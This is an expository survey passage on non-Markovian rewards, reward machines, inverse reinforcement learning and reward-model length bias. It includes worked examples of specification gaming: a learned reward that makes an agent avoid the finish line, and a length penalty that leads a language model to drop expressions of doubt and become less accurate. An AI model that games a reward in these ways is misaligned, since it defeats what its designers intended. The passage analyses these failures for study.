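The rewards along a trajectory sum to the utility of the whole trajectory minus that of the empty history, because each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once.

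For the task "visit the petrol station exactly once", suppose a history has utility 1 if it contains exactly one visit and 0 otherwise. The first visit raises the utility from 0 to 1, so it earns a reward of 1. The second lowers it back to 0, so it earns −1. All other steps earn 0. The rewards add up to 1 for a car that visits exactly once and 0 for any other car, as the task requires.

This construction works for any preferences that satisfy the four axioms, but the reward depends on h. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or an outside observer with limited memory may be unable to compute this reward.

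### The fifth axiom

A reward that depends only on the current step requires a further axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. They allow the discount factor to differ from step to step, so γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 for each possible step t. Write t·A for the outcome A with the step t put in front of it. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

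An extra first step may shrink the difference between two continuations or remove it altogether, but it may not reverse it.

It is easy to see how a Markov reward comes out of this. Let B be the empty history, give it a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the single step t. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A),

which is the usual return: the reward for this step plus the discounted value of everything after it. Bowling and colleagues prove that the implication runs both ways. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, with some discount for each step, represents them.

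"Exactly once" violates the fifth axiom. If a visit is a single step v, and A contains one visit and B none, then A has utility 1 and B has utility 0. Adding a visit at the start reverses these utilities, because v·A contains two visits and v·B contains one. The difference changes from 1 to −1, so γ(v) would have to be −1. Allowing a negative discount would still not be enough, because if B instead contains two visits, v·A and v·B both fail, which requires γ(v) to be 0.

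Including a visit count in the state removes the conflict, because the first and second visits are then different steps and can earn different rewards. Bowling and colleagues report that, in a 2022 paper, Abel and others similarly enlarged the state to repair the task with two buttons and two stations.

### The reward hypothesis

The theorem by Bowling and colleagues is part of a debate about the "reward hypothesis", Richard Sutton's 2004 claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. The theorem identifies the preferences for which the hypothesis is true, rather than confirming or rejecting it.

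Sutton's hypothesis differs from the "reward is enough" hypothesis of David Silver and others (2021), which is that maximising reward can account for intelligence and its associated abilities. An agent might become very capable by pursuing some reward even if no reward expresses some other goals. A task such as "exactly once" is therefore evidence about Sutton's hypothesis but provides little evidence about Silver's.

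Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the reward hypothesis as the third dogma. They accept the theorem but question whether its axioms suit every goal. The completeness axiom requires any two experiences to be comparable, yet a person may have no common measure for a walk on the beach and a breakfast. The independence axiom rules out some common attitudes to risk. They recommend continuing to use rewards while staying open to other ways of stating goals, including logical ones.

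Adding memory to the state resolves only violations of the fifth axiom. With a larger state, two visits can have different rewards, but any comparison that the person does not make is still missing.

### Reward machines

Using the whole history as the state makes the number of states grow exponentially with the number of steps. A robot with four actions, whose moves involve no chance, has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible histories after 20 steps. An agent that treats each history as a separate state will hardly ever encounter the same state twice, so it can reuse almost nothing it learns.

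A reward machine avoids most of this growth by keeping only the part of the history that affects the reward. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and others introduced reward machines in 2018 and extended the work in 2022. The idea is older: Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove had already used temporal logic to describe history-dependent rewards in 1996. In the general form that Le and colleagues use in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, a reward machine has four parts:

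- a finite set U of machine states
- an initial machine state u₀
- an update rule, which takes the current machine state and the environment's latest transition and gives the next machine state
- a reward rule, which takes the same inputs and gives a number

Toro Icarte and others let the update depend on propositions, such as "at the station", instead of on the transition. The designer then also needs a labelling function, which determines which propositions are true at each step.

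The machine for "exactly once" needs three states. With the rewards worked out above, it looks like this:

| Visits so far | If the car enters the station | At any other step |
|---|---|---|
| none | reward 1, change to "one" | reward 0, no change |
| one | reward −1, change to "more" | reward 0, no change |
| more | reward 0, no change | reward 0, no change |

To make the reward Markov, the designer combines the machine with the environment in what is called the product construction. Each new state is a pair (s, u), where s is an environment state and u is a machine state. When the agent acts, the environment moves to its next state with the usual probability, and then the machine updates according to its rule. If the environment has |S| states and the machine has |U|, there are at most |S| × |U| pairs.

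The car's environment has two states, so there are six pairs. One of them, "at the station with no visits", cannot occur. On the road, the car has these choices:

| Current pair | Drive on | Turn in |
|---|---|---|
| road, none | reward 0, same pair | reward 1, to (station, one) |
| road, one | reward 0, same pair | reward −1, to (station, more) |
| road, more | reward 0, same pair | reward 0, to (station, more) |

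From the station the car can only return to the road, with a reward of 0. A policy that looks only at the current pair can now succeed by turning in at (road, none) and driving on at (road, one). These two pairs were a single state in the original environment.

The machine supplies the missing memory but does not remove the effects of discounting. With γ at 0.9, the best policy is to turn in at once and never again, as intended. But a car that fails the task by turning in on its first step and again 20 steps later earns 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, while a car that succeeds with a single visit two steps late earns 0.81.

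A machine needs only three states to track the drying rule in the 2018 gridworld. On a grid of 100 tiles, that gives 300 pairs of tile and machine state, which is a strong answer to the objection that adding history to the state makes the number of states unmanageable.

Adding memory to the state is a weaker answer for tasks with many parts. If a robot must visit n places in any order, the machine has to record which ones the robot has visited, and this takes 2ⁿ states. Ten places require 1,024 states and twenty require over a million, although the temporal logic formula grows by only one short clause per place. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) point out in *DeepDFA* that, in the worst case, the size of the automaton is doubly exponential in the formula's length, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. They add that the automaton is often quite small in practice.

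Language models do not use such compression. A language model writes one token at a time, and its state is the prompt and all the text it has written so far, up to the model's length limit. A reward for the finished answer can therefore depend on anything in the text and still be Markov, as with the reward that Ayoub and colleagues gave for a correct final answer. The number of possible texts is enormous, but a neural network does not store a separate value for each one, so what it learns from one text can carry over to similar texts. This is good evidence for the reply that memory is what is missing. It also gives some support to Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, because a score of 1 or 0 for a complete answer has the form of a specification.

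### Learning in the larger state

An agent that learns on pairs has |U| times as many states to learn about, but it can exploit the way the pairs are built. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) summarises three methods from Toro Icarte and others. The first, the baseline, is ordinary Q-learning on the pairs. The second adds counterfactual experiences. After each real step, the agent also works out what the machine would have done from each of its other states. When the car turns into the station, the agent learns from that one step that the move earns 1 after no visits, −1 after one visit and 0 after more. The third method is hierarchical. It learns separate policies for moving the machine from one state to another, and a higher-level policy that chooses among them.

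Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, exploit the fact that the machine has no influence on the environment. A slippery floor is just as slippery after the robot has picked up the coffee as before. In symbols, the probability of moving from the pair (s, u) to the pair (s′, u′) under action a splits into two factors:

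P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(u′ | s′, u).

Their algorithm, QR-Max, estimates each factor separately. It builds on R-Max, which tries every action in every state a set number of times and assumes until then that the result will be excellent. Suppose there are 100 tiles, 4 actions and 10 machine states, and the agent needs 39 trials for each action (the number they used in their experiments). R-Max, run on pairs of tile and machine state, needs up to 100 × 10 × 4 × 39 = 156,000 trials. QR-Max needs 100 × 4 × 39 = 15,600 trials for the environment, plus one observation for each of the 1,000 pairs.

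The comparison of the algorithms used grids where a robot has to fetch and deliver things in the right order. The table gives the average number of steps before the learned policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

| Task | QR-Max | QR-Max with the machine's rules given | R-Max on pairs | Q-learning with a reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid, deliver a letter and a coffee | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
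| 12 × 9 office with walls and fragile objects | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| 15 × 15 maze with a good and a mediocre coffee machine | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

In the maze, Q-learning spent a long time delivering the mediocre coffee from the nearer machine. The results suggest that the larger state need not be a serious obstacle to learning, at least on grids of this size. But in all these experiments the agent could observe the machine's current state at every step, and Trapasso and colleagues exclude the case where it can't.

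### Deciding what to remember

In the examples so far, the designer chose what the machine records by following a specification they already had. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) singles out a practical kind of reward machine that gives a reward of 1 when it enters a final state from a different state, and 0 otherwise. Such a machine is little more than an automaton that checks a pass-or-fail condition and attaches a number to passing. A designer who writes one has in effect written a specification, so the two sides of the debate differ little for these tasks.

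Learning the machine from data is harder. The 2019 paper notes that several machines can produce the same rewards in one environment because they differ only on sequences of events that never occur there. Experience in that environment therefore cannot show which machine the designer meant.

Umili and colleagues study an agent that is given the machine but not told what its symbols look like. In one of their environments, inspired by Minecraft, the agent receives an image of a grid containing a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. The machine specifies the order in which the agent must visit or avoid these things, but not which part of the image shows each one. A neural network learns to recognise them by predicting the rewards that the machine should give.

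When rewarded for each stage of progress, the agent that had to learn the symbols did almost as well as one that knew them from the start. Both did worse when rewarded only for final success or failure. On tasks without forbidden items, the agent that knew the symbols reached only 70 to 80 points out of 100 before its performance fell, and the other scored lower. On tasks with forbidden items, both learned to avoid the penalty but did not complete the sequence.

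A reward at the end contains very little information about the steps before it. In a task where the agent has to visit three items in any order, the machine has eight states, and only one of them gives a reward. The reward doesn't indicate which item the agent visited last, or anything about the earlier items.

A designer could leave out the machine and let a neural network with memory work out what to keep. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested five such networks on a grid with an invisible path. A wrong step sends the agent back to the start, so it has to remember which steps were safe. (The missing information here concerns the environment instead of the task, but the agent faces the same problem of learning what to remember.)

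When the agent was rewarded only for reaching the end of the path, the five networks with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of attempts, compared with 6% for a network without memory. Adding a small reward for each step forward along the path raised the best network's success rate to 75%, but the older types of network reached only about 30%. An equally frequent reward for re-entering familiar tiles reduced success to 7% or less. To learn to use its memory, the agent therefore needed rewards that depended on the information it had to store, and the designer again had to know what that information was.

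In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) prove that a record of past behaviour, however long, can be useless for deciding whether memory matters. Their example is a maze with two actions, "wait" and "run". Waiting always shows "left" or "right" at random. In one model of the maze, running reveals whichever side appeared first. In a rival model without memory, running also gives a random result. If the agent only ever waits, it passes through every memory state of the first model, but both models predict the same observations, so the evidence never favours either.

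They also describe a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery. The planner's records can never show whether lateness on that route persists into the next period, because the planner sends no shipments there then. Murjani and Patel's algorithm checks whether a way of behaving can distinguish two models and, if it can't, finds an action that would. The algorithm needs both models as inputs, so someone must already suspect which part of the history matters.

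### Tasks that need unlimited memory

A finite machine cannot handle every task. Suppose a robot may take any number of boxes from a shelf and must later put the same number back. A machine with 50 states cannot keep track of 51 different counts, so at least two counts, say 20 and 30, must lead to the same state. After the robot puts back 20 boxes, the machine is in the same state in both cases, although the robot has finished in one and still has 10 boxes to return in the other. The same argument applies to a machine with any finite number of states.

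*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack to the reward machine. A stack is a pile of symbols that the machine can add to or remove from only at the top. The reward depends on the machine state, the current input and the top symbol. In the box example, the machine adds a symbol whenever the robot takes a box and removes one whenever it puts a box back. The robot has put back as many boxes as it took when only the initial symbol remains. With a different symbol for each colour, the machine can also check that the robot returns the boxes in reverse order.

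A stack has no maximum height, so there are infinitely many combinations of machine state and stack, and an agent can't learn about each one separately. A time limit makes the number finite. In a trial of τ steps the robot can take at most τ boxes, so τ + 1 counts are enough. The 2018 paper's specifications all have a fixed length, so each has a finite machine, though it may be enormous. For example, with boxes of two colours in reverse order, there are 2²⁰ possible stacks of 20 boxes.

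### Risk

Someone may prefer a policy that always earns a total reward of 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second earns more on average. Economists often model this caution with a utility that grows more slowly as the total increases, such as its square root. The first policy then has a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24, and the second has an expected utility of ½ × √11 ≈ 1.66.

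Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward on the original states can reproduce this kind of caution in general. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories identically, then their returns differ only by a scale factor and a constant. The square root of a return is therefore not the return of any Markov reward, unless the original reward is trivial.

Memory solves this version of the problem. If rewards are undiscounted and the state records the total so far, the designer can reward each step with the increase in the total's square root. Earning 7 at the start then gives a reward of √7, or about 2.65, while earning 7 on top of 9 gives √16 − √9 = 1. This makes the agent exactly as cautious as the square-root utility implies.

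A penalty for variance is harder to repair. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive a second 0 or 1. The designer scores a policy by its average total minus some multiple of the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, which scores higher if the multiple is above 2. An agent without memory can't follow this second policy. Bowling and colleagues note that a larger state overcomes the difficulty, because a Markov reward can favour the opposite choice once the state contains the first number.

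However, this fixes only the choice of the best policy in one small environment. The preference for low variance also violates the independence axiom. Let the multiple be 3. A sure total of 1 scores 1, and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so the sure total is better. Now suppose a coin toss beforehand replaces either option with a total of 10 half the time. The sure option then has an average of 5.5 and a variance of 20.25, while the gamble has an average of 5.75 and a variance of about 18.2. The gamble is now better on both measures, although the coin toss changed both options in the same way.

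No utility function on histories can represent a preference that depends on the variance of the agent's totals, so no reward can either, whatever the state contains. The variance depends on how far each total lies from the others the agent might have received, and these are not part of its history. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages, such as a maximum expected energy use, can also violate the independence axiom. Specifications have the same limitation, because they too score each trajectory by itself.

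### Being able to return

"Always be able to return to the start" is an example of what Skalse and Abate call a modal task, one that depends on what is possible and not only on what happens. The robot only has to avoid places it could not return from, whether or not it ever returns.

They prove that an ordinary Markov reward can express such a task in any single environment, but that, except in trivial cases, no single reward expresses it in all environments. For example, if the designer knows the building, a penalty for entering any room without a way back is enough, and the robot needs no memory.

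Memory doesn't help when the building is unknown. Two buildings might differ only in one door, which opens from both sides in the first building but locks behind anyone who goes through in the second. A robot told to stay able to return goes through the door and remains on the other side. Its history is identical in both buildings, but it has obeyed the instruction only in the first. Any reward based on the history must give it the same total in both.

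The alternative that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose also has this problem. The two robots follow the same trajectory, so a specification has to accept both or reject both. Skalse and Abate point out that the usual linear form of temporal logic covers only what actually happens. Statements about what could happen need a branching logic, such as computation tree logic, which describes all the ways the future could continue from each state.

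They give a practical reason for wanting such tasks. A simulator may underestimate how easily a robot can slip from a risky state into an unsafe one. A robot that has learned to avoid risky states is then safer in the real world than one that has learned to avoid only unsafe ones. With ordinary rewards, the designer has to identify the risky states by hand, and do it again whenever the environment changes.

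## How learned rewards take in incidental behaviour

A designer who writes a reward by hand knows the task, but someone who infers a reward from demonstrations sees only what people did, including many things the task doesn't require. For example, a cook who wants to avoid burning the soup stays near the stove. Such incidental behaviour helps in the demonstrators' own environment, so it appears in nearly every demonstration, and a learner can mistake it for the goal.

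### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used in their lava example. It works as follows:

1. Choose features, which are numbers that describe each step, such as the miles driven on a motorway. Adding up each feature along a trajectory ξ gives its feature counts, f₁(ξ), f₂(ξ) and so on.
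2. Give each feature a weight θ. The reward of the trajectory is the weighted sum R(ξ) = θ₁f₁(ξ) + θ₂f₂(ξ) + …
3. Assume that demonstrators follow each trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so that P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z. Here Z is the sum of the exponentials over all possible trajectories.
4. Adjust the weights until the demonstrations are as probable as possible.

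Under the third step, trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e (about 2.7) times as likely. Demonstrators can therefore make mistakes, but mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare. This distribution has the highest entropy of all the probability distributions that reproduce the demonstrators' average feature counts.

The adjustment in the last step has a simple form. The logarithm of a demonstration's probability is R(ξ) − log Z. If one weight rises slightly, R(ξ) rises in proportion to that feature's count in the demonstration, and log Z rises in proportion to the average count that the model predicts. The gradient for each weight is therefore

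demonstrated count − expected count.

If demonstrators do something more often than the model predicts, its weight goes up. The adjustments stop when the counts match.

Ziebart and colleagues' method is only approximate when transitions involve chance. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles chance by making each choice depend only on what has already happened. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call maximum causal entropy the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

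Once the counts match, an agent that follows the fitted model earns the same average reward as the demonstrators for any reward function that is a weighted sum of the same features. It can therefore imitate them in the same environment without knowing their true weights. The guarantee does not cover other environments, or goals the features leave out.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They assumed that drivers weigh time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors, but their 22 features described only road types, speeds, lanes and turns. A driver's dislike of stress could therefore enter the learned reward only as a penalty on certain roads or turns. Even so, the method's predicted routes for new trips shared 79% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. The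 new trips were in the same city, where the link between stressful driving and certain roads presumably still held.

### A race with one feature

As an invented example, suppose every race lasts ten steps and the learner has only one feature, "ran fast this step". The demonstrators want to win, and at each step they run fast with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps. A fast step multiplies a trajectory's probability by e^θ and a slow step leaves it unchanged, so the model predicts a fast step with probability e^θ / (e^θ + 1).

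| Weight θ | Demonstrated fast steps | Expected fast steps | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| ln 9 ≈ 2.2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The learned reward is 2.2 for each fast step and 0 for each slow one. The features don't include winning, so the model rewards speed instead. On the same track and against the same rivals, an agent that follows the fitted model takes fast steps as often as the demonstrators did and wins as often.

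On a track with no rival, the agent behaves in the same way, whereas an agent rewarded only for winning would not need to hurry. If the agent maximises the learned reward instead of following the fitted model, it runs fast at every step, even if this drains its battery or risks a fall, because the reward has no feature for battery use or falls.

The result is worse if crossing the finish line ends the trial, because the agent then stops collecting reward. Suppose the line is 20 metres away, a fast step covers two metres and earns 2.2, and the trial lasts at most 30 steps. Running straight to the line takes 10 steps and earns 22. Running back and forth in front of it for all 30 steps earns 66, so the agent does best by never finishing, even though it learned from people who were trying to win.

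Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues make the converse point, that speed can follow from wanting to win.

### Missing features

A designer can add the missing feature, but features inevitably leave out some of what the expert cared about, according to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020) write in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the features omit something essential, no amount of learning from demonstrations can make up for it. They use a neural network that builds its own features, so the designer doesn't have to list them. However, the network can only build features from its inputs. If these don't include the rival's position, it can't build a feature that shows who is winning.

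A learner may put no weight on the right feature even when that feature is available. Suppose a runner wins by running fast in at least eight of the ten steps, and the learner now has a second feature, "won the race". The demonstrators win about 93% of the time. A model with a weight of 2.2 on speed and 0 on winning already predicts 93%, so the gradient for the winning weight is zero and that weight stays at 0.

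A reward only for winning fits less well. If its weight is large enough to produce the same share of wins, it predicts only about 8 fast steps per race, because it gives no credit for running faster than necessary. The demonstrators run fast in 9 steps, perhaps because they can't be sure how fast their rivals will be. The fitted reward includes this safety margin as part of the goal. Demonstrations on a track without rivals would help show whether they value speed itself, because people who only want to win would slow down there.

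### Missing memory

Trajectories with the same feature counts have the same probability under the maximum entropy model. If the features record only which room a robot is in, visiting the kitchen and then the office gives the same counts as visiting them in the opposite order. In a symmetrical building, the model therefore predicts both orders equally often, even if every demonstrator goes to the kitchen first. With four rooms, it predicts the right order with probability 1/24.

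Memarian and colleagues tested this with a simulated aircraft that had to visit several kinds of region in a set order. In the hardest of their three tasks, it had to visit buildings, trees, barrels, stones and then buildings again, and any other order counted as a failure. On ten new maps, agents trained on rewards learned without memory completed the three tasks 0.2%, 2% and 0.3% of the time. The reward was a neural network and didn't rely on hand-picked features, so a missing feature can't explain the low completion rates.

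Another version had four bits of memory, one for each kind of region, which recorded whether the aircraft had been there. It succeeded 93%, 89% and 11% of the time on the three tasks. Memarian and colleagues attribute the 11% to the second visit to the buildings, which a bit that is already set can't record. Their own method inferred an automaton that tracked progress through the task, and it succeeded 96% of the time on the hardest task. But it also used yes-or-no answers about which orders complete the task, which demonstrations alone don't provide. The four-bit version didn't use such answers, so its success on the two easier tasks is clearer evidence that memory made the difference.

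Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, say the 2020 experiment shows that inference without memory often finds no reward at all. They infer a reward machine from behaviour alone. On the 2018 gridworld with the drying rule, an agent trained on the inferred machine earned as much as the expert, but they had told the learner in advance that the machine had three states and which reward values it could use.

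Copying the demonstrators' actions without inferring a reward also fails if the copy has no memory. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give an example with 1,000 positions in a line. A demonstrator starts at a random position, chooses left or right at random, and keeps going in that direction, so it always reaches an end within 1,000 steps.

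A policy whose only input is the current position has no information about which way the demonstrator was going. About nine in ten demonstrators passing position 900 are heading right, because far more of them started to its left than to its right. The policy therefore moves right with probability 0.9 there, and with probability 0.5 in the middle. It moves back and forth with a drift towards the nearer end, and reaches an end within 1,000 steps only about 86% of the time (1 − e⁻²). More data doesn't improve this, but adding the current step number to the policy's input does, because the policy can then match how often the demonstrators are at each position at each step.

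The same problem occurs with human demonstrators. When people guide a robot arm to open a drawer, they pause at the handle, perhaps to check the grip. If they always wait ten steps before pulling, each demonstration pairs the same observation with "wait" ten times and "pull" once. A policy without memory that imitates them therefore waits with probability 10/11 at each step. It pulls immediately in 9% of attempts and waits at least 20 steps in 15%.

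On a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks, Lazzati and colleagues' policies succeeded 69% of the time when they acted on the current observation and 94% when they acted on one from five steps earlier. Memory explains only part of this improvement, since the gain on a task was barely related to how much the demonstrators' behaviour depended on the past. Older observations also helped because small errors had less time to build up.

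The pause could also distort a learned reward. Suppose one of the features is "hand on the handle". The demonstrations contain ten steps with the hand there, probably more than a model with zero weights would predict. The feature would then get a positive weight, and an agent that maximises the reward might keep holding the handle without ever opening the drawer.

### The lava example

The lava example uses the 2018 grid without its water and drying tiles, so the task is only to recharge without touching lava. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues applied maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to their demonstrations, with three yes-or-no features: "on a lava tile", "on a recharge tile" and "is wet". With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximised the learned reward avoided the lava and recharged.

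They then removed the recharge tile in the top left corner and kept the same reward and discount factor. A safe route to a charger still existed, but the route with the highest return now went through the lava.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a charger earns 10 and ends the trial, a lava tile costs *p*, and other tiles earn 0. The robot has these routes:

| Route | Return with γ at 0.69 |
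|---|---|
| safe route to the charger that is later removed, reached on the fifth move | 10 × 0.69⁴ ≈ 2.27 |
| over lava on the third move, to another charger on the fourth | 10 × 0.69³ − 0.69²*p* ≈ 3.29 − 0.48*p* |
| safe detour to that other charger, reached on the ninth move | 10 × 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.51 |

On the original grid, the robot stays out of the lava if *p* is above about 2.1. Once the nearer charger is gone, it stays out only if *p* is above about 5.8. A learned penalty of 5 therefore keeps the robot out of the lava on the original grid but not on the changed one. Raising γ to 0.95 would fix this case, because the detour would then be worth 6.6 and the lava route 4.1.

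This failure arises because the demonstrations don't distinguish a lava penalty of 5 from one of 50. The learner had features for lava and chargers, the only things the task concerns. The task doesn't require memory either, because a suitable Markov reward exists. With any penalty above 6.9, the robot would stay out of the lava however long the detour, because a charger reached at least one move after the lava adds at most 0.69 × 10 to the return, measured from the moment of crossing.

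The maximum entropy principle doesn't determine the size of the lava penalty either. If demonstrators never touch lava, the gradient for the lava weight is zero minus the number of visits expected under the current weights. This is negative at every finite weight, so an exact fit would increase the penalty without limit. In practice, a learner stops after a certain number of updates or includes a term that keeps the weights small. The size of the penalty then depends on these settings, and so does the robot's safety on the new grid.

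### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Researchers call this problem partial identifiability, because the data narrow down the possible rewards but do not identify a single one. The maximum entropy model rules out some of these rewards, such as a reward of zero everywhere when demonstrators clearly prefer some routes, but many others remain.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states how many remain when the learner knows the demonstrators' policy exactly. If r is one reward that explains the policy, then so is

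r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where Φ gives each state any number at all, and E[Φ(s′)] is its average over the possible next states. No amount of data from the same environment can distinguish r′ from r. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same freedom for tasks of fixed length. For any policy that sometimes takes every action, one can choose the value of every state at every time, except for a value of zero at the end, and exactly one reward will produce both that policy and those values.

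The extra terms cancel only if the transitions stay the same. Suppose going through a green door earns 1 and going through a red door earns 0. The green door leads to a hall and the red door to a yard, and the trial ends one step later. Let Φ be 10 in the hall and 0 elsewhere, with γ at 0.9. Under r′, going through the green door earns 1 − 9 = −8, and the next step earns 10, or 9 after discounting, so the total is still 1. The red door still gives 0. If the same r′ is used in a building where the green door leads to the yard and the red door to the hall, the totals are −8 for green and 9 for red. An agent with this reward would choose the wrong door, even though the reward fit the demonstrations perfectly.

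If the reward can depend only on the state, the lecture note gives a condition on the transitions under which the demonstrations determine the reward up to an added constant. That constant can still affect behaviour. In the ten-step races, subtracting 3.2 from every step's reward lowers every total by 32 points, so the fit is just as good. A fast step now earns −1 and a slow one −3.2. On the track where finishing ends the trial, an agent with the original reward avoids the line, but an agent with the new reward runs straight to it, because that earns a total of −10 and running back and forth earns −30.

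Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set and treat it as the true one. They recommend choosing the behaviour with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards in the set. This works well in the lava example, which uses invented numbers. For any true penalty above 2.1, the detour loses at most about 1.8 compared with the best route, while the loss from crossing the lava has no upper limit.

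Caution works less well for the race. Finishing loses 44 points under one reward, and failing to finish loses 20 under the other, so neither choice is safe. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that some problems have no good cautious answer, and that the learner then needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

Giving the reward memory increases this ambiguity, because every Markov reward remains a candidate alongside all the rewards that depend on history. Topper and colleagues excluded the machine that always gives zero reward, and set their algorithm to favour machines with few rewards and few changes of state.

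### Reward models that prefer longer answers

If learned rewards took in incidental behaviour mainly because they lack memory, a reward that depends on the whole trajectory should avoid the problem. The reward models used to train language models are a good test, because each is a neural network that gives a complete answer a single score.

People usually train reward models on comparisons between two answers. The standard assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

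exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))),

which is the maximum entropy formula with only two trajectories. If people choose the longer answer nine times out of ten, and "is the longer answer" is the only feature, its weight is ln 9, as for speed in the race. The data are comparisons instead of demonstrations, but the mistake is similar. Better answers may often be longer because they explain more, so length can take the place of quality.

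*A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that in two settings, 70% to 90% of the increase in reward during training came from longer answers. More recent reward models are also biased by length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics questions. For each question, they paired a wrong answer first with a correct one and then with a wordier version of the correct one. The wordier versions averaged 477 words and the originals 171. A model with no length bias would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases, but none of the five did.

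An older reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers selected the training data to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that standard reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer mathematics answers.

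This evidence weakens the part of the 2018 argument that attributes the problem to the Markov restriction. These scores have all the memory they need but still depend on an incidental feature. A pass-or-fail condition could have the same flaw, for example if it passed any race with nine fast steps. Memory is necessary for learning tasks like the aircraft's, but it isn't enough to identify which of several correlated features people care about.

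In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that more comparisons of the same kind can't settle this either, because many rewards explain the same preferences however large the sample. They also show that removing one incidental feature can strengthen another. They trained a small language model with a length penalty added to the reward. With the strongest penalty, its average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while its accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same.

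Confidence and factual accuracy stayed the same in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that expressions of doubt make answers longer. Reward models already give lower scores to answers that contain them. Fein and colleagues found that adding such a phrase to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A length penalty further rewards the language model for leaving these phrases out, even when its answer is wrong.

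## Learning a specification from demonstrations

Incidental behaviour in demonstrations makes it harder to infer a task, whether as a reward or a specification. The method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues takes the environment's transition probabilities, a set of demonstrations and a list of candidate specifications. It compares how often demonstrators satisfy each candidate with how often an agent acting at random would. If demonstrators often satisfy a specification that random behaviour rarely satisfies, they are probably trying to satisfy it.

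### Scoring a candidate

Let *c* be a candidate's chance rate, the probability that an agent satisfies it when it picks every action at random. Let *s* be the demonstrators' success rate. Following the maximum entropy principle, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that demonstrators succeed with probability *s* and are otherwise as random as possible.

Because a trajectory can only pass or fail, this assumption leads to a short formula. If a random agent passes with probability *c* and demonstrators pass with probability *s*, then demonstrators are *s*/*c* times as likely as the random agent to produce any given passing trajectory, and (1 − *s*)/(1 − *c*) times as likely to produce any given failing one. If *c* is 10% and *s* is 90%, these ratios are nine and one ninth.

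If *n* out of *N* demonstrations satisfy the candidate, its score is the product of these factors:

(*s*/*c*)ⁿ × ((1 − *s*)/(1 − *c*))ᴺ⁻ⁿ.

The learner doesn't know *s*, so it uses the observed share *n*/*N*. When every demonstration passes, the score is simply (1/*c*)ᴺ.

Suppose five demonstrations all satisfy two candidate specifications, one with a chance rate of 10% and the other with a chance rate of 50%. The first scores 10⁵ = 100,000 and the second scores 2⁵ = 32, so the first is 5⁵ = 3,125 times as probable. A specification that every trajectory satisfies has a chance rate of 100% and scores 1.

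The method tolerates mistakes in the demonstrations. If only four of the five demonstrations satisfy the candidate with the 10% chance rate, its score is 8⁴ × (0.2/0.9), or about 910. That is still higher than the score of the other candidate, which all five satisfy.

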